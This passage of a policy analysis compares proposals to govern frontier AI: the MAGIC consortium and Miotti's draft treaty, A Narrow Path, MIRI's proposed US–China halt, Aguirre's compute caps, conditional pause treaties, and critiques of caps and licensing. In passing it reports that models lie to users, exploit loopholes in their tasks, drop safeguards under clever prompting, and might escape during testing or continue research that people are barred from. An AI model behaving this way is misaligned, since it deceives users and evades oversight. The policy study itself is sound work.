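Miotti planned for the system to spread from one country. The United States or Britain would impose a national compute cap, possibly by executive order, and build the emergency system. It would then draft a treaty and present it at a summit six months after the one at Bletchley Park. By November 2024, a year after Bletchley, most of the major AI powers would have signed. Members would have access to MAGIC's technical expertise, while countries that refused would face export controls on chips and possibly other sanctions.

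This timetable failed almost immediately, and no country has adopted a compute cap. President Biden signed his executive order at the end of October 2023, but it required only reports, and its general threshold was a hundred times higher than Miotti's cap. The next summit took place on schedule in Seoul in May 2024. It mainly produced voluntary commitments by AI companies, and *Taking control* had already graded voluntary measures as "insufficient".

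### The draft treaty

The treaty Miotti had prepared for this process has 14 articles and borrows from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The table shows its main obligations.

| Article | What members would have to do |
|---|---|
| II | Ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulate those above 10²¹, and ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright |
| III and X | Meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds |
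| IV | Prepare and test plans for halting a training run or withdrawing a model |
| V | Report large concentrations of advanced chips, and negotiate a procedure for independent inspections |
| VI | Negotiate in good faith to create an international agency |
| VII | Work together on sharing the benefits of safe AI |
| VIII | Set up an emergency hotline between leaders and protect whistleblowers |
| IX | Negotiate to end any AI arms race |
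| XIII | Give six months' notice before withdrawing |

The treaty never mentions MAGIC or exempts it, although Miotti calls the consortium a "concrete and promising proposal" in the introduction. The closest equivalent is the agency in Article VI, which would enforce the rules and research how to control very powerful AI. It could also lift the upper threshold if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Until then, nothing in the text lets the agency exceed the threshold. It would have to work in some country, and each member promises to prohibit all development above the threshold, civilian or military. MAGIC could not train a model the size of GPT-4 without breaking the treaty, so members would need a further agreement to create the exemption.

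The ban is also broader than the one in the MAGIC paper. It covers the possession and use of systems above the threshold as well as their development, and makes no exception for older models. If the United States had ratified the treaty in 2023, OpenAI would have had to shut down GPT-4. The treaty separately bans human-level AI, regardless of compute. A system counts as human-level if it matches human performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and GPT-6 Astra probably does.

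Some of the treaty's drafting would make it hard to enforce. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training arithmetic with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that most of a training run doesn't count. The treaty also doesn't say how many chips make a "large concentration". Members must report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. The United States and China, where most of the likely suspects are based, both have vetoes there.

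The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, whereas the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43 ratifications. This low threshold suits a plan in which a small group starts and others follow, but it would also allow two countries with no AI industry to bring the treaty into force, with no effect on frontier models.

### What the papers leave open

Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what legislation would enforce it. They offer MAGIC as "one positive vision of the future" and accept that other bodies, such as a scientific panel or an inspectorate, could work alongside it. Their conclusion sketches a route much like the one in *Taking control*, from national moratoriums in a few countries to a treaty.

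The MAGIC proposal cites the Montreal Protocol, under which the world phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can act together. The precedent suggests that diplomacy can work, but manufacturers could switch to substitute chemicals and keep selling refrigerators. A company that obeyed the MAGIC moratorium would have no substitute for its frontier models until the exempt laboratory produced a safe one.

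*Taking control* also cites opinion polls. In a YouGov survey that the campaign group ControlAI commissioned in Britain, 78% supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 74% wanted the government to prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. Neither goal would require respondents to give anything up, so support might be lower for a plan that took GPT-4 away from its users or gave one institution a monopoly.

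The papers also say almost nothing about how MAGIC would make decisions. They don't say who would pay for it, how members would vote, or who would appoint its director. The most important decision would be whether a new model was safe enough to build. *Taking control* leaves this to MAGIC's researchers and "world leaders", with no procedure for when they disagree. The 2023 papers don't explain what would happen if the United States believed the evidence and China didn't. These gaps matter more for MAGIC than for an ordinary research institute, because no other laboratory could legally check its work by building a similar model.

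### From MAGIC to *A Narrow Path*

Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, which published a much longer plan in 2024, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024). Tolga Bilge had earlier drafted a treaty with an exempt laboratory of its own. The new plan has three phases:

- **Safety:** countries pass laws that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Stability:** international institutions keep those limits from collapsing under rivalry between states.
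- **Flourishing:** scientists work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

The second phase divides MAGIC's functions among several bodies. An international commission would oversee the rules, a tribunal would settle disputes, and a joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would do the research. This removes one awkward feature of the 2023 design, in which MAGIC would have set limits for everyone else while being exempt from them. As in 2023, countries would impose limits at home first and build the shared institutions afterwards.

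The first phase also relies less on compute alone. It would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and those that can escape from their surroundings, and would require developers to show that their models stay within known limits. When a reader objected that the ban on AI improving AI was too onerous, the team behind the plan replied that it covers only "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation instead of written by programmers. Another reader pointed out that this describes nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. That is true of the definition, but the ban applies only to what these systems do to other AI. It would still rule out a growing share of the work in AI companies, where models now write much of the code.

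The cap rose a thousandfold after 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path* prohibits training above 10²⁷ FLOP and requires a licence above 10²⁵. The 2023 cap would have outlawed the leading models of its day. The new cap was above the training compute of every publicly known model when that edition appeared, and it still is, although GPT-6 Astra is only 6% below it. A government could adopt it without making anyone delete a product, which presumably makes it easier to propose. However, it also allows every model built in the meantime, including many that the 2023 papers treated as too dangerous for a company to train.

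The plan also limits computing speed, and these limits are much stricter than its cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on total compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list a prohibition above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and regulation above 10¹⁷. The higher figure is the top speed of about 10,000 H100s. A cluster that fast would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP and would reach only about 9 × 10²⁵ in a nine-month run. For a developer with one cluster, the practical cap is therefore about a tenth of the official one. GPT-6 Astra's total compute would be legal, but OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips, each faster than an H100, so the hardware would exceed the speed limit at least tenfold.

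That gap may be intentional. If nobody is allowed to own a cluster that can reach the cap quickly, inspectors have years to notice a run heading for it. A developer could try to link several smaller clusters, so regulators would have to decide when separate machines count as one cluster. Some supporters of a cap have not accepted a higher one. Scher and colleagues kept the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in their draft treaty of November 2025, when the largest known training runs had already used several hundred times as much.

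ControlAI now also campaigns for national licensing. Under its policy briefs, cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a licence, track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Companies that build products on a licensed model would also need a licence, but approval would be automatic if they didn't make the model significantly more capable. According to the American brief, this requirement would stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use of it.

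Miotti's public case has since moved towards prohibition. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), another essay for TIME, calls for a ban on superintelligence and again cites the recovery of the ozone layer as proof that the world can act in time.

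## A halt that exempts no one

MAGIC's supporters hope that one careful laboratory could work out how to build advanced AI safely while everyone else waits. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think nobody should try yet. Their draft agreement of November 2025 proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades and would exempt no laboratory.

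### Why an international laboratory would not help

The argument starts from the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers can't write goals into a model, and they can't yet read its parameters to predict how it would behave in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point out that leading models lie to users, exploit loopholes in their tasks and drop their safeguards when requests are cleverly worded, despite their developers' efforts. Developers can correct these failures afterwards because current models are too weak to do irreversible harm, but they might not get that chance with a superintelligence.

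Changing who builds advanced AI doesn't help if the problem is a lack of knowledge. Scher and colleagues write, "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values", and they count regulators and international standards bodies among those who don't know. A monopoly would free MAGIC from the pressure to race, but its scientists would know no more about alignment than anyone else.

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The agreement doesn't depend on such a strong claim, because Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt. They also think many experts put the risk at around that level, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance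 of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, and most respondents presumably put the chance below 10%.

### What the agreement would prohibit

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, using only methods on an official list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
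| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The last rule exists because Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, whereas Miotti's 2023 treaty would have shut down GPT-4. They estimate that by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so governments can't recall them, but they can try to stop people from substantially improving them. Allowing existing models makes the halt much less disruptive, but it also leaves current dangers in place. If the developer of Heron, the invented model that helps novices with pathogens, had finished training it a day before the agreement took effect, the training limits would not stop the firm from selling it.

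The agreement exempts no organisation, but its technical body could authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

The agreement would also require each country to move every set of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days, and inspectors would monitor these facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the enforcement methods of eight proposals, and only this one would gather chips in this way. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* likens them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

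The number 16 follows from the limits on training. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s.

They would therefore take about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP, and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. On either calculation, someone with an unmonitored cluster could easily carry out a run that should have had approval, but a prohibited run would take years.

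The limit on further training is much easier to break. The same cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or in 73 days under Scher and colleagues' assumptions. A small group could download a powerful model and train it further, well past the legal limit, without owning enough chips to attract an inspector. Scher and colleagues say the hardware limit might have to fall to eight H100s, which would only double these times.

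### A council of two

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. All its decisions would need both countries' consent, and either could veto the technical body. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

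*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same training limits but spreads power more widely. Its council has 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. A developer could start a monitored run if the agency hadn't replied within 30 days.

The two-country council reflects who leads in AI and needs fewer governments to agree before it can act. But short-notice inspections of suspicious sites also need consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. In the 15-member version, a majority could order one. To compensate, Scher and colleagues rely partly on American and Chinese intelligence agencies, and members would promise not to conceal anything from them.

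Enforcement would start with diplomacy, sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage an AI project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Members could also use these measures against countries that never joined. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A small country might take the threat of enforcement seriously, but the threat is much less credible against the two countries that run the council.

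### Why research would have to stop too

A compute cap limits ability only if training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² FLOP after t years, where

3ᵗ = 100, so t ≈ 4.2.

If a halt did not cover research, then a little over four years after it began, someone with 16 H100s could train that model in 18 days without anyone's permission.

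Inspectors could try to keep up by monitoring smaller and smaller clusters. The limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and a fifth of an H100 after four. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then inspectors would need to monitor some home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

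Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such discovery could undermine the agreement with little warning, and a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that it would fall below any threshold.

The agreement would therefore restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose models, training spread across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to allow under supervision and which to ban. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

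Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and the restriction could also block useful safety work. For example, an earlier version of this ban might well have covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which serves both safety and capability.

To enforce the ban, governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Scher and colleagues would also consider paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

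The list of approved training methods provides another check. Someone who secretly finds a better method still has to train a model with it to benefit. If they do that at a monitored site, inspectors can see the unfamiliar method in the code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that this check fails if a group does both the research and the training in secret data centres. Theoretical work on a different kind of AI would be even harder to detect, since it might involve only a few people and ordinary computers.

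### How long the halt would last

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race. But they want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and a government prepared for a long halt can still agree to a shorter one. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, they expect governments will need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

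One objection is that a short pause could be enough if AI does the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. An AI system capable enough to solve the alignment problem may already be dangerous to build.

They leave the exact terms for ending the halt open, but suggest four conditions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they take on.
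- Experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

The project in the last condition resembles MAGIC, but governments would set it up to end the halt, whereas MAGIC would operate from the start.

The first two conditions may be hard to meet during the halt. Researchers could study existing large models, but a method that worked on those might fail on far more capable ones. The exception for safety evaluations could therefore be one of the most important clauses in the agreement. Researchers might never gather the evidence needed to end the halt if the exception were narrow, but developers could use a broad one to get around the cap.

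The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions, so either could prolong them indefinitely. The halt could also collapse. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might come to fear a secret foreign project more than the danger of building superintelligence themselves. AI could then advance quickly, because the chips would still exist. But the potential for a rapid advance would be smaller than under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, since the council could limit chip production and research into better chips would have stopped.

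### The risk of authoritarian abuse

This agreement would give governments powers they could easily abuse, such as monitoring scientists' employment and controlling who may use large numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous. They expect a private company to build superintelligence, and if the company could control it, one to ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts publications on nuclear weapons. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

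This answer is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else would be accepting more surveillance now to avoid a tyranny that may never arise. The draft's safeguards are also uneven. It protects whistleblowers in detail and offers them asylum, but it lets each government set its own penalties for banned research, provided they are proportionate and strong enough to deter. A footnote suggests that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Independent courts might limit such powers, but not every member country would have them.

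### Aguirre's higher caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, would stop development at a much higher level and proposes no exempt laboratory. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind anything an AI system produces. A second cap would limit how fast the system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the top speed of a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

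Aguirre's first cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, but he counts compute more strictly. If a developer distils a large model into a small one, the large model's training compute counts towards the small one's total, which would close the loophole that worries Bommasani and colleagues. This rule could also put GPT-6 Astra over the cap. By the public estimate, Astra's own training was only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP below the cap, so the total would exceed it if OpenAI trained Astra partly on the output of an earlier model that took more compute than that to train.

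Aguirre expects the caps to prevent runaway superintelligence, but he doubts they would prevent human-level AI powerful enough to do serious harm. He would address that danger with licences and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless. The strictest liability would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could avoid it by showing that a system was weak in at least one of the three, or that it was safe and controllable.

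Aguirre would begin with the US government asking companies to stop any run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, while warning other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't take similar steps. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency to adjust the caps. The agency could raise them once developers could offer something like mathematical proof of safety. In the longer run, he would leave humanity free to build more powerful AI, after much more scientific work and a global discussion.

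Aguirre's proposal doesn't ban research into better methods, so his caps would weaken unless the agency kept lowering them. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the agency would have to cut the first cap tenfold about every two years to hold ability constant. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators lower the threshold when a new model matches the best earlier results on a broad set of tests with less compute. Aguirre accepts that compute caps will become harder to maintain and sees them mainly as a way to gain time.

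### Agreeing now to pause later

Governments could also let development continue but commit to stopping it if it becomes too dangerous. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a treaty of this kind in Time in November 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues worked out the terms in 2025. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and periodically test models above it during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its government would have to ensure that development paused. Scholefield and colleagues explicitly reject an exemption for an international laboratory.

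Their wording leaves the burden of proof unclear. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If the evidence is inconclusive, the first standard suggests that development stops and the second that it continues. The halt also became narrower between the two versions. In the original proposal, countries would halt all potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The later version pauses only the model that failed, so a competitor with a similar model could continue until its own model was tested.

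| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the ban starts | When the agreement takes effect | With a US pause, followed by an international agreement | When safety institutes find an unacceptable risk |
| How long it lasts | Decades if necessary | No fixed term, with adjustable caps | No fixed term |
| What lifts it | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project, with US and Chinese consent | Very strong safety guarantees, or other countries' refusal to match the US pause | Presumably, a finding that the risk has become acceptable |
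| A new model like Heron | Illegal to train | Legal, but the developer must register it | Legal until testers judge its help with pathogens unacceptable |

The conditional treaty requires the least of governments today, which probably makes it the easiest of the three to sign. Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a pause that depends on detecting one may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive monitoring. While governments wait, chips continue to spread, and states may build secret facilities.

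The same reasoning now counts against part of the plan. The plan allowed existing models to keep running because, as of August 2025, they didn't seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. Since then, AI companies have handed more of their research to their models. A halt adopted today would therefore have to include monitoring of what the best existing models do. Otherwise, AI systems might continue the research that people are forbidden to do.

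## The case against caps and licences

Opponents of caps and licences fall into two groups. Some reject any legal limit on how capable AI may become. Others would accept limits, even strict ones, but think training compute is the wrong thing to measure. The groups share many arguments, but only the second would accept limits based on a better measure.

### What delay would cost

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected to the Sanders–Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. ITIF considers these benefits already tangible, while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". It wants safety research to continue alongside development,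 and fears that a ban would give China the lead.

ITIF puts no figure on the loss, which would depend heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that more capable AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 3% a year, and that a law postpones this by T years. From then on, output would be lower than it would have been by

1 − (1.02 / 1.03)ᵀ.

A 30-day delay would cost about 0.08% of output, a one-year delay about 1%, and a 20-year halt about 18%. On these numbers, ITIF has a strong argument against a halt lasting decades but a weak one against a short review.

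The loss in this example never goes away, because later growth starts from a lower base. An essay in Lawfare makes the same point about innovation, since new innovations build on earlier ones. It adds that laws tend to stay in force unless they have an expiry date. S.2938 would expire after seven years, but the Sanders–Casar ban would be permanent.

Supporters of caps reply that a cap would only delay the benefits, whereas nobody could undo a catastrophe. Most economic gains would still arrive later, but a delayed treatment can't help a patient who has already died. Supporters also point out that specialised work would remain legal, including drug discovery under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. But the benefits ITIF hopes for would come largely from general-purpose systems, which a cap would forbid. Calling the risks speculative doesn't settle the dispute, because the benefits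 of unbuilt models are speculative too.

Licences would cause delay even if the regulator approved nearly everything. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) contrasts AI development cycles, which often last months, with American safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. If training compute kept growing 4.3-fold a year, the largest runs would be about 1,500 times bigger by the end of a five-year review. Castro, ITIF's president, chose an extreme comparison, since the White House's voluntary framework allows only 30 days. But a regulator that demanded proof of safety nobody can yet supply could take far longer.

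Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has a different worry about release licences. She told Politico that many of the worst risks come from how companies use models internally. A barrier to release would do nothing about those risks, and would lengthen the time a company had a powerful model that outside experts couldn't examine. This is more a reason to regulate earlier, as the draft SAFE Act would, than a reason not to regulate.

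### What governments could do with the power

Governments would need new powers to enforce a cap. MAGIC's designers want a directory of advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues would let governments track where AI researchers work. A registry meant to find illegal training runs would also show officials which universities, companies and campaign groups could run a large model without a cloud provider. As training methods improved, governments would have to monitor smaller clusters too. MIRI answers that a private company in control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

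Licensing would give officials a different kind of leverage. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue can demand concessions. These might begin as sensible safety measures and end as controls on speech. Castro argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all the company's new models.

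Broad definitions would increase this leverage. The Sanders–Casar bill sets a number for "advanced" AI, 10²⁵ operations, which officials couldn't quietly reinterpret. But its definition of superintelligence has no number, so the new department would have a lot of say over what is illegal and when the pause ends. A compute threshold protects companies better in this respect than a capability threshold, because a developer can check for itself whether it is above the threshold.

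The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed what officials can do without a licensing law. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, recounts that Anthropic believed officials had already tested the model and found it safe. The government then justified the export controls with verbal evidence and no report from expert evaluators, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to have them lifted. Londoño considers this worse than a formal "FDA for AI". The FDA is slow and sometimes political, but it must judge specific risks on technical grounds, and a vetting law passed by Congress would provide public reasons and a chance to appeal.

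Blocking a licensing bill would therefore not take away the government's power to punish AI companies. Londoño accepts this and wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and clearly limits the regulator. In October, Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, was still warning that this power has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. A licensing statute with a published standard, deadlines and appeals would meet much of this objection, while a secretive one would make the problem worse.

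### Who could afford a licence

Londoño also expects regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Frontier AI is especially vulnerable because much of the expertise sits in about five companies, and a regulator would have to hire from them and rely on them for information. A captured regulator might approve those companies' models too easily and ask more of newcomers. This would harm both safety and competition, so supporters of licensing have as much reason to fear it as opponents do.

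Even an honest regulator could favour large firms, because applying for a licence doesn't cost less for a smaller firm. If the evidence for a licence cost $5 million to prepare, it would more than double the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, for which the chip time now costs a little over $3 million. It would add less than 2% to the cost of a 10²⁷ FLOP run.

Setting a high threshold, the usual way to spare small developers, protects them only while they stay small. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that a rule aimed at the most compute-intensive models automatically exempts smaller developers. But a start-up that wants to challenge the leaders must eventually cross the threshold, and would then face the full cost of compliance without the leaders' income or legal staff.

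Informal rules can also favour incumbents. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at a White House meeting about the testing framework. A small laboratory can hardly prepare for rules that only its larger competitors have discussed with the government. The biggest developers have also sought an exemption from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request "a ruse", though it supports holding safety talks under a different structure.

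A cap can also entrench incumbents if it lets people keep using existing models. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra while nobody else could legally train anything close to it. Governments could respond with price controls or by making companies share access, but the draft was written to stop superintelligence and does little for customers who have to buy from a few protected suppliers.

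### Just below the line and just above it

The most detailed criticism of compute thresholds comes from two people who want frontier AI regulated, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who later signed the pacing letter. Their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), observes that no research singles out models above 10²⁶ FLOP as especially likely to be catastrophic. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, chose the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

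Ball and Ramakrishnan have no objection to proxies as such, since the law uses them all the time. Like Sara Hooker, they think this one tracks danger poorly, and they expect the counting to become harder as well. They ask, for example:

- If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does that computation count as training?
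- If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, does a small model built to that design count as being above it too?

Such details could determine whether safety duties apply to Heron. The version trained on 19 trillion tokens used 9.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. If a crash forced the firm to repeat 1% of pre-training, and the rule counted the repeated work, the total would rise to 1.006 × 10²⁵. Safety duties would then apply, although the model would be no more dangerous. If American states answered these questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

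Developers would have a reason to interpret every ambiguity in their own favour and keep their training compute just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to investigate how companies train their models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think would use up scarce staff without making anyone safer. As its methods improve, a developer can also match last year's best model while staying below the threshold.

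A threshold burdens harmless models that exceed it. This is a serious objection to caps, which would make those models illegal, but a fairly minor one to thresholds that only select models for scrutiny.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think capability thresholds solve the problem. They argue that such thresholds discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities, and that for now the public depends largely on the companies to look for them.

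### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which would apply rules to large developers instead of particular models. Their illustrative law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Because the test is based on spending, it would include a start-up with billions from investors and no sales, which would face lighter requirements under California's revenue test.

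They compare AI to banking. A manufacturer usually can't make a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. A rule about models would miss similar failures inside an AI company, such as letting a rival state steal a new training method or hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems.

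Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Testing either model alone could miss the danger of combining them. Supervising the whole company is more likely to catch it.

This approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A company that updates its models every few weeks could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report big decisions in between.

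A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Small developers are a harder problem. Heron can help novices with pathogens, yet its final training run would cost a few million dollars in chip time, so its developer would probably spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to dangerous models behind the frontier, beyond investing heavily in making society more resilient.

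Entity-based rules could apply before a dangerous model exists, because a company's planned spending is enough to trigger them. Whether they would prevent such a model depends on the duties they impose. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave these open, with options ranging from disclosure to licences and constant inspection, as in nuclear power. A government could even attach a cap to a spending test, but it would then need to define which activities the cap forbids.

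### Regulating uses and paying for harm

Another alternative is to regulate what people do with AI. According to Forkast, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles in early September 2026, which advise against new AI regulators and favour applying each sector's existing rules. A medical regulator would then deal with AI diagnosis, and a financial regulator with AI trading. Koonin (2026), in a paper for the Hoover Institution, considers such domestic regulation broadly feasible but is much more doubtful about regulating development at the global frontier, partly because compliance is so hard to verify.

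Rules on use suit harms that depend on the setting, such as a biased loan decision. They can't prevent a dangerous model from being built, and they do little about a model that deceives its users or escapes during testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such tendencies can arise in training and that the user may be the victim.

These rules are not always lighter, either. In 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

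Castro prefers liability as the model for how law should treat AI. He compares AI models to publications, which Americans can issue without permission but can be sued over afterwards for fraud or defamation. Liability gives a company that expects to pay for harm a reason to prevent it, and the government doesn't have to decide which precautions are worthwhile.

Liability gives developers the weakest incentive to prevent the largest harms, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $20 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large accidents, but no court could award damages after human extinction. Liability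 is therefore a useful addition to other rules, as in Aguirre's plan and the SAFE Act, but it can't replace them if the aim is to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

Ball has also proposed a hybrid of liability and private regulation. The government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers, and developers that joined voluntarily would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that Ball sees this as a transitional system, until there is better evidence about real-world risks. The private bodies could set standards before a dangerous model existed, but a developer could avoid those standards by not joining and accepting the risk of lawsuits.

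### The Joint Commitment and self-regulation

The current American experiment in self-regulation is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, date it to 29 September 2026 and also call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls.

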